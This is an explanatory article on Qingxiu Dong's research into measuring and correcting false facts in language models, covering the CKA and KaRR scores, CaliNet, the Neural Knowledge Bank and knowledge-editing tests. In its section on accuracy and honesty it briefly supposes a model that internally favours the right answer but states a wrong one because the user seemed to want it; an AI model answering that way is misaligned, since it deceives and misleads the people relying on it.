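# What Qingxiu Dong's research implies for detecting and correcting false knowledge in language models

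## False knowledge in language models and Dong's four papers

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. In the process it also learns information about the world, some of it false. Qingxiu Dong, then a doctoral student in computer science at Peking University, co-wrote four papers on this problem in 2022 and 2023. The papers offer two scores for detecting false facts and three methods for correcting or adding facts. Dong and her co-authors worked with models such as Google's T5 and Meta's OPT, which are now several generations old.

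### How a model answers from its parameters

If someone asks a model what Shakespeare did for a living and gives it no search engine or documents, the answer has to come from its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. The model turns the prompt into vectors, passes them through a stack of layers, and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, rather than looking Shakespeare up in a table. If the training text often linked Shakespeare with plays in sentences about work, "playwright" gets a high probability.

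Nearly all current language models use the Transformer architecture, whose layers have two main parts. The attention part lets each position in the text draw on other positions, so the gap after "Shakespeare worked as a" carries information about both the man and the question. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) explain in their survey, *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, that the feed-forward part then adds information from the layer's own weights. Several researchers describe the feed-forward part as a memory made of keys and values. A key responds to a certain pattern in the incoming vector, and the matching value shifts the output towards certain words. Dong, Dai and colleagues (2022) started from this picture in *Calibrating Factual Knowledge in Pretrained Language Models* when deciding where in a model to correct facts.

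To test such knowledge in bulk, researchers write each fact as a fact triple, made up of a subject, a relation and an object. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, use the triple (Shakespeare, occupation, playwright). A template turns the subject and the relation into an unfinished sentence, which is given to the model, and the tester measures how probable the model makes the object. The same triple can be worded in many ways. "Obama was born in Hawaii" and "The birthplace of Obama is Hawaii" express the same fact, and "dramatist" can replace "playwright".

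The triples come from knowledge graphs, which are large databases of facts in this form. The KaRR paper, whose score is called the Knowledge Assessment Risk Ratio, draws mainly on T-REx, a collection of 11 million triples aligned with about three million Wikipedia abstracts. In practice, a "false" answer is one that disagrees with the knowledge graph. The difference between disagreeing with the graph and being wrong hardly matters for birthplaces and national borders. It matters more for facts that change, since T-REx dates from 2018, and for claims that historians dispute, since a triple cannot record doubt.

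### Missing, wrong, outdated and unstable facts

When a model gives a wrong answer, at least four different conditions could lie behind it.

The model may lack the fact altogether and still produce an answer, because the prediction step always yields some word. In the 2022 paper with Dai on the correction method CaliNet, Dong and colleagues gave T5 the sentence "Alice Hollister is a ... by profession". The correct completion was "film actress", but the leading candidates in the model's last layers were "writer" and "lawyer". The team observed that wrong predictions were usually frequent words like these, so T5's answers look more like defaults than stored errors about Hollister.

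The model may also hold a wrong fact. The CaliNet paper uses the capital of Sri Lanka as an example and gives Kotte as the right answer. If a model answered Colombo, the country's largest city, however the question was phrased, it would have a stable association between the subject and the wrong object, rather than no association.

Outdated facts were once correct, so a repair has to change the model's answer about the present without changing its answer about the past. Wang and colleagues give the example of changing a model's answer to the question of who is president of the United States from Trump to Biden, an update that is now out of date itself. After that edit, the model still has to answer that Trump was president in 2018.

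Finally, a model may answer correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. Dong and colleagues open the KaRR paper with a case of this from Alpaca-7B, a model that Stanford researchers had fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA. Given the prompt "William Shakespeare's job", Alpaca produced "playwright". Given "the job of Swan of Avon is", it produced "boatman". Swan of Avon is a nickname for Shakespeare. ChatGPT had trouble of a similar kind: it named both playwright and teacher as his occupations, then answered "No" when asked whether he was a teacher. (The authors count "teacher" as correct. Biographers have little more for it than a report that John Aubrey wrote down in the seventeenth century, so this is also a case where a triple hides a dispute.)

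The paper uses these examples to separate accuracy from reliability. It treats accuracy as a yes-or-no result on a single prompt, and reliability as the degree to which a model answers correctly across prompts that mean the same thing. A test with one prompt per fact would have given Alpaca full marks on Shakespeare.

It is less clear which fact Alpaca got wrong. The model may not have reliably known Shakespeare's occupation. It may equally have known his occupation but not that the nickname refers to him, in which case "boatman" is a reasonable guess from a phrase containing a water bird and a river. Retraining the model on more sentences about Shakespeare being a playwright would help with the first problem but probably not the second.

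Dong's papers mostly do not sort errors this way. In the CaliNet paper, a model has correctly learned a fact if and only if it scores that fact above the possible wrong ones. Anything that fails this test counts as false knowledge, whether the model has a firm wrong answer or none at all. This is convenient for measurement because the tester only has to look at outputs. But a count of false facts can't be used to tell how many are wrong answers that need overwriting and how many are facts the model never learned.

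### Accuracy, honesty and two senses of calibration

Factual accuracy is also distinct from honesty. An answer is accurate if it matches the world and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. A model trained on text that consistently named Colombo as the capital of Sri Lanka could give that answer honestly and be wrong. If a model's internal states favoured Kotte but it answered Colombo because the user seemed to want that answer, it would be dishonest.

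Whether language models have beliefs in a sense strong enough for this contrast is contested. One modest measure of belief is consistency across paraphrases, which Peter Hase and colleagues used, as Dong and colleagues report. By that standard, Alpaca had at most a partial belief about the occupation of Shakespeare, also known as the Swan of Avon, so there was little for it to be honest or dishonest about. In any case, Dong's scores assess accuracy by comparing a model's outputs with a knowledge graph. A model could score perfectly and still, in other circumstances, assert things that its internal states represent as false.

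In statistics and machine learning, "calibration" usually means the match between confidence and success. A model is well calibrated if, for any probability p, a fraction p of the answers to which it gives that probability are correct. So a model that gives each of ten candidate birthplaces a 10% probability, and is right one time in ten, is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless for finding out where someone was born.

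In the CaliNet paper, however, calibrating knowledge means correcting it. Dong and colleagues find the facts that a model has wrong and train it towards the right ones. They judge the result by how many facts still fail their detection score, how well the model predicts true and false sentences, and how often its answers match the correct ones. None of these measures compares the model's confidence with how often it is right. Knowledge calibration could correct a hundred facts in a model and leave it just as overconfident about everything else.

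### Knowledge editing and its three tests

A developer who finds a false fact could retrain the model from scratch on better text, but this is extremely expensive. Ordinary fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller set of new examples, costs less. But it doesn't constrain how the parameters change, and Wang and colleagues point out that the model may therefore lose knowledge it already had. Knowledge editing aims to change only the model's answers about chosen facts, without retraining it from scratch.

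The survey formally defines an edit as replacing the object of a triple (s, r, o) to give (s, r, o′). For every prompt x that asks about that subject and relation, the edited model's output f′(x) should be the new answer. For every other prompt, f′(x) should equal the original model's output f(x). Three standard tests follow from these two requirements.

The most basic test is whether the edit takes effect. The tester asks the edited model the question whose answer the edit was meant to change and counts how often the new answer appears. Wang and colleagues call this accuracy, but it measures agreement with the editor's target, o′, which need not be true, so a method that reliably installed Colombo as the capital of Sri Lanka would pass.

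The test of generalization ("generality" in the survey) uses other wordings of the same question. If a developer has updated the model's answer about the president of the United States, a question about the country's leader or head of government should get the new name too. Alpaca's nickname problem shows why this test is needed. An edit that works only for the prompt used in training has hardly taught the model the fact.

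Specificity, or "locality", measures whether an edit leaves unrelated answers unchanged. Updating the American president, for example, should not change the model's answer about the British prime minister. Testers cannot check every unrelated prompt, so they choose a sample. The choice matters because questions about cooking will rarely show any damage from an edit about presidents. One method in the survey, SERAC, comes with a harder test that uses unrelated prompts closely resembling the edited one. Testers compare the edited model's answers with the original model's, so an old error that survives the edit counts as a success.

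Generalization and specificity are in tension, and the border between them is not always obvious. For example, an edit that changes who the president is may also have to change the answer to a question about the president's party. Wang and colleagues treat such consequences as a separate property, portability. They also distinguish between testing many edits made at once and testing edits made one after another, where each new edit may undo the last. A method that handles a single edit well can still do badly on any of these measures.

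The survey's definition covers both methods that add parameters to a model and methods that leave the model unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt. Dong and colleagues treated editing more narrowly in the CaliNet paper. They distinguished it from knowledge calibration because they thought existing editing methods mostly changed a model after it had been fine-tuned for a particular task. They wanted to correct the model before fine-tuning, so that every later use would inherit the correction. The two aims are still similar enough to judge both by the three tests.

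### The four papers and their authors

The earliest of the four papers, from the summer of 2022, presents the Neural Knowledge Bank (NKB), a set of extra memory slots added to a model and trained to hold additional facts. The CaliNet paper, from October 2022, pairs a detection score, Contrastive Knowledge Assessment (CKA), with a small trained module that corrects the facts the score picks out. The KaRR paper, from May 2023, scores how reliably a model produces a fact across many wordings. A fourth paper, from later that month, introduces in-context knowledge editing (IKE), which corrects a fact by placing the correct version in the prompt with worked examples.

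Dong's role in the four papers varied. She and Damai Dai are joint first authors of the CaliNet paper, and she is the first author of the KaRR paper. Dai led the Neural Knowledge Bank work and Ce Zheng led the work on IKE, with Dong as a co-author of both. The CaliNet design also relies on an earlier study, led by Dai, of where Transformers store facts. It is fair to call the four papers a line of research in which Dong took part throughout, but less fair to credit her alone with its methods. In the KaRR paper, Dong and her co-authors mention correction as a possible next step once a tester has found an inconsistency, and they cite CaliNet as one way to do it.

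Dong took her first degree in mathematics at Minzu University of China in 2021. Her homepage lists Zhifang Sui as her doctoral supervisor at Peking University, and research internships at Microsoft Research Asia, Shanghai AI Lab and Tencent. It gives her current focus as synthetic data generation and the self-improvement of language models, so factual errors are no longer her main subject. The page describes her as a fourth-year PhD student, but it is probably out of date, since its latest dated entries are from 2024.

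Her more recent papers give a better idea of where she works. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for reasoning its way to the correct next token. That paper, from June 2025, lists her affiliations as Microsoft Research and Peking University. *The Era of Agentic Organization* (Chi, Dong and colleagues, 2025) and *Multiplex Thinking* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), both about more efficient reasoning, list only Microsoft Research. Neither gives her job title or indicates whether she has finished the doctorate.

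Some of Dong's recent work still concerns stored knowledge. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, March 2026) describes a method that extracts lessons from a model's interactions with users' environments and trains them into its parameters. The researchers tested it on text-based games and checked that performance outside the training tasks held up, which is similar to the specificity test for edits.

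Dong's homepage has no statement about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. In the CaliNet and KaRR papers, she and her co-authors give practical reasons for studying false knowledge: factual errors hurt performance on tasks such as question answering, and inconsistent answers affect how far people can trust what a model writes. The four papers' implications for alignment therefore have to be inferred from their methods and results.

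## Detecting false knowledge: the CKA and KaRR scores

Correcting a model's false facts starts with finding them. When Dong and her co-authors began, the usual tool was LAMA, a test that Fabio Petroni and colleagues introduced in 2019. LAMA turns each triple into a sentence with a gap, and the model passes if it ranks the triple's object as the most likely word for the gap. CKA and KaRR both address faults in this test.

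### What goes wrong when only the top answer counts

When a question has several right answers, LAMA's rule can mark a correct prediction wrong because it compares the model's top prediction with only one of them. In the CaliNet paper, Dong and colleagues use the sentence "Germany shares border with ...", for which the model's top three answers were France, Russia and Austria. France is correct, but the model fails under LAMA's rule because the triple named the Czech Republic.

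LAMA can also overestimate what a model knows, because some words occur together so often that a model will pair them whatever the sentence is about. The model ranked "Hindu" first for a sentence about the religion that the Indian philosopher Adi Shankara is affiliated with, which LAMA counts as knowledge, but it also ranked "Hindu" first for a sentence about the religion he is against. In the KaRR paper, Dong and colleagues add that a model can get the native language of the actor Jean Marais right only because his name looks French.

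Templates can also be ambiguous. The KaRR team found that after "was born in", most of the leading predictions were dates or months rather than places, so a model can fail such an item even if it knows the birthplace.

### CKA: changing the relation

CKA keeps the subject and the right answer fixed and changes the relation. If a model has learned that X is a subclass of Y, it should find Y more probable after "X is the subclass of" than after "X is the parent class of". The score for a fact (s, r, o) is

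CKA = (P(o|s,r) + α) / (mean of P(o|s,r′) + α)

Here P(o|s,r) is the probability of the right object given the subject and the true relation. The mean runs over several false relations r′, and α is a smoothing constant. Dong and colleagues took the true templates from LAMA and wrote three false ones by hand for each relation. They counted a fact as false if its score fell below 1.

Suppose a model gives the right object a probability of 0.02 under the true relation, and 0.03, 0.01 and 0.05 under three false ones. The mean of the last three is 0.03. With α at zero the score is 0.02/0.03, or 0.67, so the tester flags the fact. (A larger α pulls the score towards 1 but never across it, so at this threshold the same facts fail.)

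CKA can test whether a model knows that Germany borders the Czech Republic without a list of Germany's other neighbors, because only the Czech Republic's probability matters. That fact scores 4.45. Adi Shankara's religion scores 0.98, just under the threshold, because his general association with Hinduism raises both the numerator and the denominator. This result is a little odd, since a user who asked about his religion would get the right answer. CKA flags the fact because the model's answer barely depends on the question.

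Dong and colleagues applied CKA to T5-base and T5-large, with samples of 100 and 1,000 facts from T-REx. The False Rates were 48.10% and 51.34% for T5-base, and 46.20% and 45.04% for T5-large. The team concluded that the models stored nearly half of the facts incorrectly.

A False Rate so close to 50% is hard to interpret. If a model ignored the relation and its probabilities varied only with accidents of wording, the right object would still beat the false prompts about half the time. So a False Rate of 48% could come from a model that has learned half the facts and fails the rest, or from one that has learned almost none and passes half by luck. Another result from the same experiment suggests luck. Before any correction, T5-base produced exactly the right answer for only 0.63% of the test items in the 100-fact set. Exact match is a strict measure, and T5 may have added words around a correct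 answer, but 0.63% is still far below the 52% that passed CKA. Because CKA is a ratio, a fact can pass comfortably even when the model gives the right object very little probability. For example, 0.0002 against 0.0001 gives a score of 2.

The score also depends heavily on the false templates. Dong and colleagues compared "The native language of [X] is [Y]" with templates meaning that X cannot speak, has learned or is teaching Y. The mean score over 1,000 facts was 13.92, which they considered a clear overestimate and attributed to the templates about learning and teaching being too broad. A person can learn or teach almost anything, so any one language gets a small share of the probability, whereas in a sentence about a native language, most of the probability goes to languages. The same templates would probably also give a wrong language a high score.

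### False belief or ignorance?

Even with well-matched templates, CKA does not distinguish false beliefs from ignorance, because it uses only the right answer's probability and not how the rest is distributed among other answers.

Suppose two models are asked for the capital of Sri Lanka. Both assign a probability of 0.02 to the correct answer, Kotte, under the true relation and an average of 0.03 under false ones, so both score 0.67. The first model assigns Colombo a probability of 0.90, while the second spreads its probability over dozens of cities, with none above 0.03. Both add one fact to the False Rate, although only the first model has a wrong answer to overwrite.

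A tester could tell these cases apart by recording the most probable wrong answer for each wording and checking whether it stays the same. Neither CKA nor KaRR does this. KaRR uses many wordings, but only to measure support for the right answer.

### KaRR: how much the subject and relation help

For KaRR, Dong and colleagues adapted the risk ratio, which epidemiologists use to compare how often a disease occurs in people who were exposed to something and people who were not. In KaRR the event is the model producing the right object, and the "exposure" is naming the relation or the subject:

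KaRR_r = P(o|s,r) / P(o|s)

KaRR_s = P(o|s,r) / P(o|r)

KaRR = √(KaRR_r × KaRR_s)

For Shakespeare's occupation, KaRR_r divides the probability of "playwright" after "Shakespeare worked as a" by its probability when the relation varies, as in "Shakespeare married a". KaRR_s divides the same probability by the probability of "playwright" when the person varies, as in "Dante worked as a". The final score is the geometric mean of the two ratios.

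Each of these probabilities covers many wordings. For each available wording of the subject and relation, the tester adds up the probabilities of every known name for the object, such as "playwright" and "dramatist". The tester then combines the results, giving more weight to wordings to which the model assigns a higher probability. The team collected about 1.4 million aliases and 3,488 relation templates to supply these wordings. Because of the weighting, a model's score drops very little if it fails only on a rare nickname, as Alpaca did on "Swan of Avon".

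In one invented example, P(o|s,r) is 0.20, P(o|s) is 0.005 and P(o|r) is 0.01. The ratios of the first probability to the other two are 40 and 20, and the score, their geometric mean, is 28.3. This is above the threshold of 22 that Dong and colleagues set, so the model counts as knowing the fact. In a second invented example, the three probabilities are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.25, so the ratios are 3 and 1.2 and the score is 1.9. The model counts as not knowing this fact, even though it is more likely to give the right answer than in the first example.

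### Does KaRR penalize common answers?

By definition, KaRR can't exceed 1/√(P(o|s) × P(o|r)), because a probability can't exceed 1. To reach 22, the geometric mean of the two baseline probabilities has to be below about 0.045. Suppose a model gives "American" a probability of 0.20 for the nationality of an unnamed person and 0.05 after a particular person's name with no relation stated. The highest possible score is then 10, even if the model is completely certain, and right, that this person is American.

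There is a case for some penalty, because a model that calls everyone American shouldn't get credit for being right about the Americans. But if Americans are common enough, a model that calls only the Americans American also fails a fixed threshold.

According to the appendix to the KaRR paper, the team estimated the baselines from a small sample of alternatives, four by default, instead of computing them in full. The estimate assumes that all subjects and relations are equally likely. A common answer will usually be probable for the sampled alternatives too, so it is still penalized, but the ceiling is no longer strict. As the appendix's formulas stand, each prompt's contribution includes the probability of the prompt's own text, which doesn't cancel out of the ratio. A fact about a famous person could therefore pass partly because the name is common, while an equally well-learned fact about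 an obscure person fails. With only four samples, the score also depends a good deal on chance, and the team found that with fewer than four the results agreed only weakly with human ratings.

Dong and colleagues also scored the two ratios separately. The relation ratio was higher in all 20 models they tested, often by a wide margin. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, for example, scored 45.36 on the relation ratio and 6.02 on the subject ratio. The relation narrows the answer to a type of thing, such as an occupation, and the subject determines which one is correct. The low subject scores could mean that the models had learned little about individual subjects, or that the answers were common for the relation anyway.

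### Results for 20 models

The team sampled up to 20 facts for each of 600 relations, for a total of 10,691 facts. A model's overall KaRR score is the percentage of these facts above the threshold. OPT-175B, the largest model, scored highest at 23.06, so by this standard even the best model showed reliable knowledge of less than a quarter of the facts. T5-large scored lowest at 3.22. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the same family, though LLaMA's score rose only from 12.37 at 7 billion parameters to 14.56 at 65 billion.

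The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 13.86. Alpaca and Vicuna, which other groups made by fine-tuning that model to follow instructions, scored 8.24 and 19.50. Dong and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning can make a model less reliable about facts, and that training on text from a more knowledgeable model, as with Vicuna, can add knowledge.

Style may explain part of the difference. In one of the paper's examples, the smaller, 7-billion-parameter Alpaca continued "William Shakespeare worked as a" with "a playwright, poet, and actor". The answer is right, but because Alpaca repeated the "a", a score based on the probability of "playwright" directly after the prompt would indicate weaker knowledge.

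### How KaRR compared with human judgement

To check the score, the team asked annotators to write prompts for 410 facts and had other annotators rate the answers of GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. They measured agreement between KaRR and the ratings with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and reflects how often two rankings put a pair of items in the same order. The result was 0.43, which means that, ties aside, KaRR and the raters ordered about seven pairs in ten the same way.

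In a separate test, the team took facts from 14 relations and replaced the true objects with frequent but wrong ones. A good method should accept few of these false facts and many of the true ones. The table compares KaRR with two versions of LAMA, which check whether the object is the top prediction or among the top ten. It also includes ParaRel, which requires consistent answers across paraphrases, and K-Prompts, a simple average over wordings. The figures for true facts are calculated from the reported gaps.

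| Method | Kendall's tau | True facts accepted | False facts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA, top 1 | 0.17 | 3.81% | 3.81% |
| LAMA, top 10 | 0.08 | 16.98% | 64.29% |
| ParaRel | 0.22 | 3.17% | 2.66% |
| K-Prompts | 0.32 | 7.54% | 0.00% |
| KaRR | 0.43 | 16.88% | 1.94% |

KaRR clearly does better on this test than LAMA, which accepted true and false facts at the same rate when it used only the top prediction. But the false objects were words that GPT2-XL already tended to predict for the relation, and KaRR's baseline penalises exactly these words. The test is therefore weaker evidence of how well KaRR detects rarer errors. It also doesn't measure how many true facts with common objects KaRR would wrongly reject.

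KaRR flagged 95.18% of the facts that human raters judged GPT2-XL not to know. This recall is less impressive given that KaRR rated about 88% of the full set of 10,691 facts as unknown to GPT2-XL. If the proportion was similar among the 410 facts, flagging 88% of them at random would give a recall of about 88%, and flagging all of them would give 100%. Judging the method also requires its precision, the share of flagged facts that the raters agreed were unknown. The threshold of 22 is a further complication, because the team chose it to match the proportion of facts that humans thought GPT2-XL knew and then applied it to 19 other models.

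Dong and colleagues acknowledge that KaRR is slow, because every fact needs many prompts, and that it covers only single triples, not facts that a model has to combine. It also requires access to the model's output probabilities, so a tester who can only read the model's written answers can't compute KaRR.

### Looking for knowledge inside the model

CKA and KaRR both rely on output probabilities, and later work suggests that these probabilities can understate what a model has stored. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of right and wrong answers in which the right answer scores higher. Unlike CKA, this measure compares the scores of Kotte and Colombo directly.

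They computed the measure in two ways for about 1,700 questions and three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The external version used the models' output probabilities, including the probability of answering "True" when asked whether a given answer was correct. The internal version used a simple classifier trained on a model's hidden states, the vectors passed between its layers, to predict whether an answer was correct. Relative to the best external score, the internal version found 40% more knowledge on average, ranging from 14% more for Llama to 57% more for Gemma.

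One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" only 0.012. The classifier still ranked "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above all the wrong answers, although from the outputs alone this looks like a firm false belief. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer first even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

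So when a model fails CKA or KaRR on a fact, it may have stored the fact without using it, rather than lacking it or holding a false belief. It is unclear how common this is in larger models. Gekhman and colleagues tested four relations with one wording per question, and they used only small models because larger ones required too much computation.

### Extracting millions of facts

LAMA, CKA and KaRR can find errors only in facts that someone has chosen to test. An alternative is to ask the model for everything it will say about a subject, then do the same for each new person, place or thing it mentions. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to extract 100 million triples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for $14,000. The approach needs only written answers, so it works on models whose probabilities are not public.

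Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, checked samples of these triples by giving another language model the top web search results for each. That model judged 75% of them true. GPT-4.1's accuracy is higher on MMLU, a widely used exam-style test of general knowledge, at 90.2%. The team also examined by hand 50 triples that they couldn't verify. In 32 of them, the object was wrong but usually closely related to the right answer.

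Some errors can be found without an outside source. If A is married to B, then B is married to A, but only 16% of the spouse statements had a matching statement in the other direction. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 directly about 100 of the missing statements. It gave the right spouse in 9% of cases, returned nothing in 13% and made something up in the rest.

A true triple can look false when a name in it is ambiguous. "Munich", for example, may mean the city or the 2005 film. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, August 2026) presents 38.4 million triples in which each entity has a description to prevent this confusion. Human checkers found 94.5% of a sample of 200 true. An automatic judge put the figure at 92.8% with the descriptions and 80% without them. The rise from 75% in the earlier audit can't be attributed to a gain in knowledge alone, because the extraction method and the judging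 also changed.

### Counting wrong answers and admitted ignorance separately

Current benchmarks partly address the problem of ignorance by letting models decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and does not penalize declining. It also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong, partial and declined answers. At the launch in November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81% and Grok 4's was 64%. GPT-5 therefore answered about 49% of all questions wrongly, more than it got right.

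Scores have risen a lot since then. In October 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. On the revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score, roughly the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 46, which implies that it answers about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%.

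This scoring separates a model that says it doesn't know from one that gives a wrong answer, but it counts a wrong guess and a settled false belief each as one wrong answer.

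## Correcting facts with added parameters: CaliNet and the Neural Knowledge Bank

Once a score such as CKA has flagged a fact, a developer has to decide which of the model's parameters to change. In both CaliNet and the Neural Knowledge Bank, Dong and her co-authors left the existing parameters alone and added new ones to a feed-forward layer, because they viewed that layer as a key-value memory.

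### The feed-forward layer as a memory

A feed-forward layer receives a vector h for each position in the text and multiplies it by two matrices in turn. Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Knowledge Bank for Pretrained Transformers*, treat each row of the first matrix as a key k and the matching row of the second as a value v. The layer compares h with every key, turns each result into a weight w, and adds up the values in proportion to their weights:

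w_i = f(h · k_i)

output = w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + ...

The function f turns negative results into zero or nearly zero, so a value whose key doesn't match the input adds almost nothing. T5-base, the 220-million-parameter model in most of these experiments, has 3,072 key-value pairs in each such layer.

A value can favor a word because the model scores each word by comparing the model's final vector with the word's embedding, a vector learned in training. If a value points in the same direction as the embedding of "Norway", adding it makes "Norway" more probable. Dai and colleagues inspected 100 values from the slots they had added to T5 and found that 85 corresponded to a specific entity, such as a place or a date. They also examined the questions that most strongly activated each of 100 keys and found a common theme for 78 of them, such as the language of Egypt or the schools that famous people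 attended. They counted a theme if at least two of the top five questions shared it, which is a generous standard.

### Does a fact have a location?

If a model stores facts in particular places, one could correct a fact by finding its place and editing there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. To locate each fact, they added noise to the subject's vectors until the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original vectors a few layers at a time to see which layers brought the answer back. They then edited each fact at several layers with ROME, a weight-editing method.

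The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked. Adding where each fact seemed to be stored raised this to only 94.8%. The best layers for editing were much the same wherever the tracing had placed the fact.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, went further, calling the memory theory "at best, an oversimplification". They applied the method Dai had used to locate facts in individual neurons and found that it located grammar just as well. Switching off one neuron made plural words such as "these" less likely, but also "scattered", which only tends to appear with plural nouns. They concluded that these layers hold patterns of word use, not facts. ROME's edits looked similarly shallow. After an edit that replaced "dentist" with "lawyer" as the person to see about a toothache, GPT-2 XL still recommended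 a dentist for "tooth pain".

These results weaken the explanation for CaliNet more than the method, which adds new slots and so doesn't depend on knowing where the old fact is stored. Dong and colleagues found that CaliNet worked best in the last layers of T5's decoder, the half of the model that generates the answer, and took this to agree with Dai's finding that later layers store more facts. Hase's experiment makes that inference hard to defend. A simpler explanation is that the last layer's output goes almost directly into the word scores, so little later computation can disturb a correction made there.

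### How CaliNet corrects a fact

For each flagged fact, Dong and colleagues fill in more than five sentence templates from ParaRel, a collection of paraphrases for 38 relations, and hide either the subject or the object. For Obama's birthplace, one training sentence omits "Hawaii" after "Obama is originally from", and another omits "Obama" before "was born in Hawaii". The test sentences use different templates, so they measure generalization, but only to other short sentences of the same kind.

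The module is a miniature feed-forward layer with its own keys and values. It receives the same input H as the original layer, and the model adds the two outputs:

FFN′(H) = FFN(H) + ΔFFN(H)

Training teaches the model to fill in the hidden words and adjusts only the module's parameters. Dong and colleagues argue that the update therefore won't affect how the model stores other knowledge. The model's original parameters do stay fixed, but its answers to other questions could still change. The module runs on every input, so it will also influence the model's response to an unrelated question that happens to match one of its keys.

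In one example, T5 had to complete a description of *Le Matin* as "an ...-language work". Before the correction, its leading candidate in the last layer was "English". With CaliNet attached, the top two were "francophone" (the target) and "French". Dong and colleagues take the rise of related words like "French" as a sign that the module learns more than a fixed string.

### Results on the flagged facts

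To correct 100 facts, CaliNet used 64 slots, or about 0.1 million parameters, and cut T5-base's False Rate from 48.10% to 17.09%. As an upper bound, the team retrained all 220 million parameters on the same sentences, which cut the rate to 13.29%. The gap between the two methods was probably six test items, since all the percentages for this set fit a total of 158. The share of exactly right answers rose from 0.63% to 81.65% with CaliNet and to 87.34% with full retraining.

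Full retraining did more harm than CaliNet to the model's other predictions. The team measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, on sentences with randomly hidden words. Perplexity rose from 89 to 117 after full retraining but fell to 54 with CaliNet. However, the sentences came from the fact test data, so the results are weak evidence of how well the model handles other subjects.

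CaliNet's share of exactly right answers fell as the number of facts grew, from 100% for 10 facts to about 71% for 1,000 and just over 60% for 5,000. A shortage of slots doesn't explain the drop, because with 1,000 facts, increasing the slots from 256 to 3,072 raised accuracy only from 71.18% to 73.12%. With 256 slots, there were about four facts per slot, so the slots don't store one fact each.

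### The TriviaQA test

A correction is more useful if it also helps a model answer questions that people actually ask. To test whether CaliNet's corrections do, Dong and colleagues fine-tuned T5 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and collected questions that it got wrong. They trained CaliNet on T-REx facts that mentioned anything named in those questions, then fine-tuned the corrected model on TriviaQA in the same way.

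The model's answers became correct on 6.78% of the 811 targeted questions, or about 55. Its accuracy on the other questions fell from 23.53% to 23.02%. The paper doesn't give the total number of questions, but its overall accuracy figures imply roughly 10,000, so the drop is about 47 answers. The gains and losses nearly cancel, so overall accuracy rose only from 21.63% to 21.70%.

Even the 55 gains may not be due to CaliNet. The targeted questions were all ones the first model had got wrong, so its score on them was necessarily zero. Fine-tuning the same uncorrected model again, with the examples in a different random order, would probably also turn some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong. Dong and colleagues report no such control run, and differences this small may be noise. The test may also understate what CaliNet can do, because the added facts only had to mention something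 in the question and often may not have contained the answer. Full retraining gained about as many targeted answers as CaliNet did but lost more than twice as many others.

### The Neural Knowledge Bank

Unlike CaliNet, the NKB adds knowledge in bulk. Dai and colleagues doubled the size of the last feed-forward layer in T5-base's decoder by adding 3,072 slots, about 5 million parameters. For each question set, they retrieved related Wikipedia articles, hid names and dates in the text, and trained the model to fill them in, updating only the new slots. They then fine-tuned the whole model to answer the questions without retrieving any text.

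The average score on three question sets rose from 20.0 to 23.2, above the 21.7 of T5-large, a model more than three times the size. About three quarters of the gain came from the biomedical set, HEAD-QA, where the score rose from 3.7 to 11.0. HEAD-QA had only 436 test questions, so that rise amounts to about 32 more correct answers. The other two sets each improved by a little over one point. HEAD-QA may have gained most because, as Dai and colleagues suggest, T5's original training text contained little medicine, which would have left more to add.

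Because the team froze the original model during this training, adding the NKB did not change its summarization and translation scores. When they updated all the parameters instead, the average score on those tasks fell from 29.6 to 25.3.

### Editing a single vector

The NKB also allows a very small edit. For a question with a wrong answer, Dai and colleagues find the slot with the highest weight and change its value:

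v += λ(e_target − e_original)

Here e_target and e_original are the embeddings of the new and old answers, and λ sets the size of the change. The edit moves the value towards the new answer and away from the old one.

The team tried this on 67 questions from WebQuestions with one-word answers. With λ at 0.07, 98.5% of the answers changed as intended. To measure side effects, they asked five other questions after each edit, and 2.7% of those answers changed, or about nine of 335. Lowering λ to 0.03 halved the success rate and reduced the side effects to 1.5%. They measured success only on the original question, so the experiment doesn't show whether an edit also works when the question is worded differently.

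A side effect of 2.7% per edit could become serious over many edits. If each edit changed a random 2.7% of the other answers, independently of the rest, about 93.5% of them would change at least once over 100 edits (1 − 0.973^100). This is an extrapolation, and Dai and colleagues didn't measure it. Repeated edits might keep changing the same answers, which would leave more of the others intact. But even at half the rate, under the same assumptions, about 74% of answers would change at some point.

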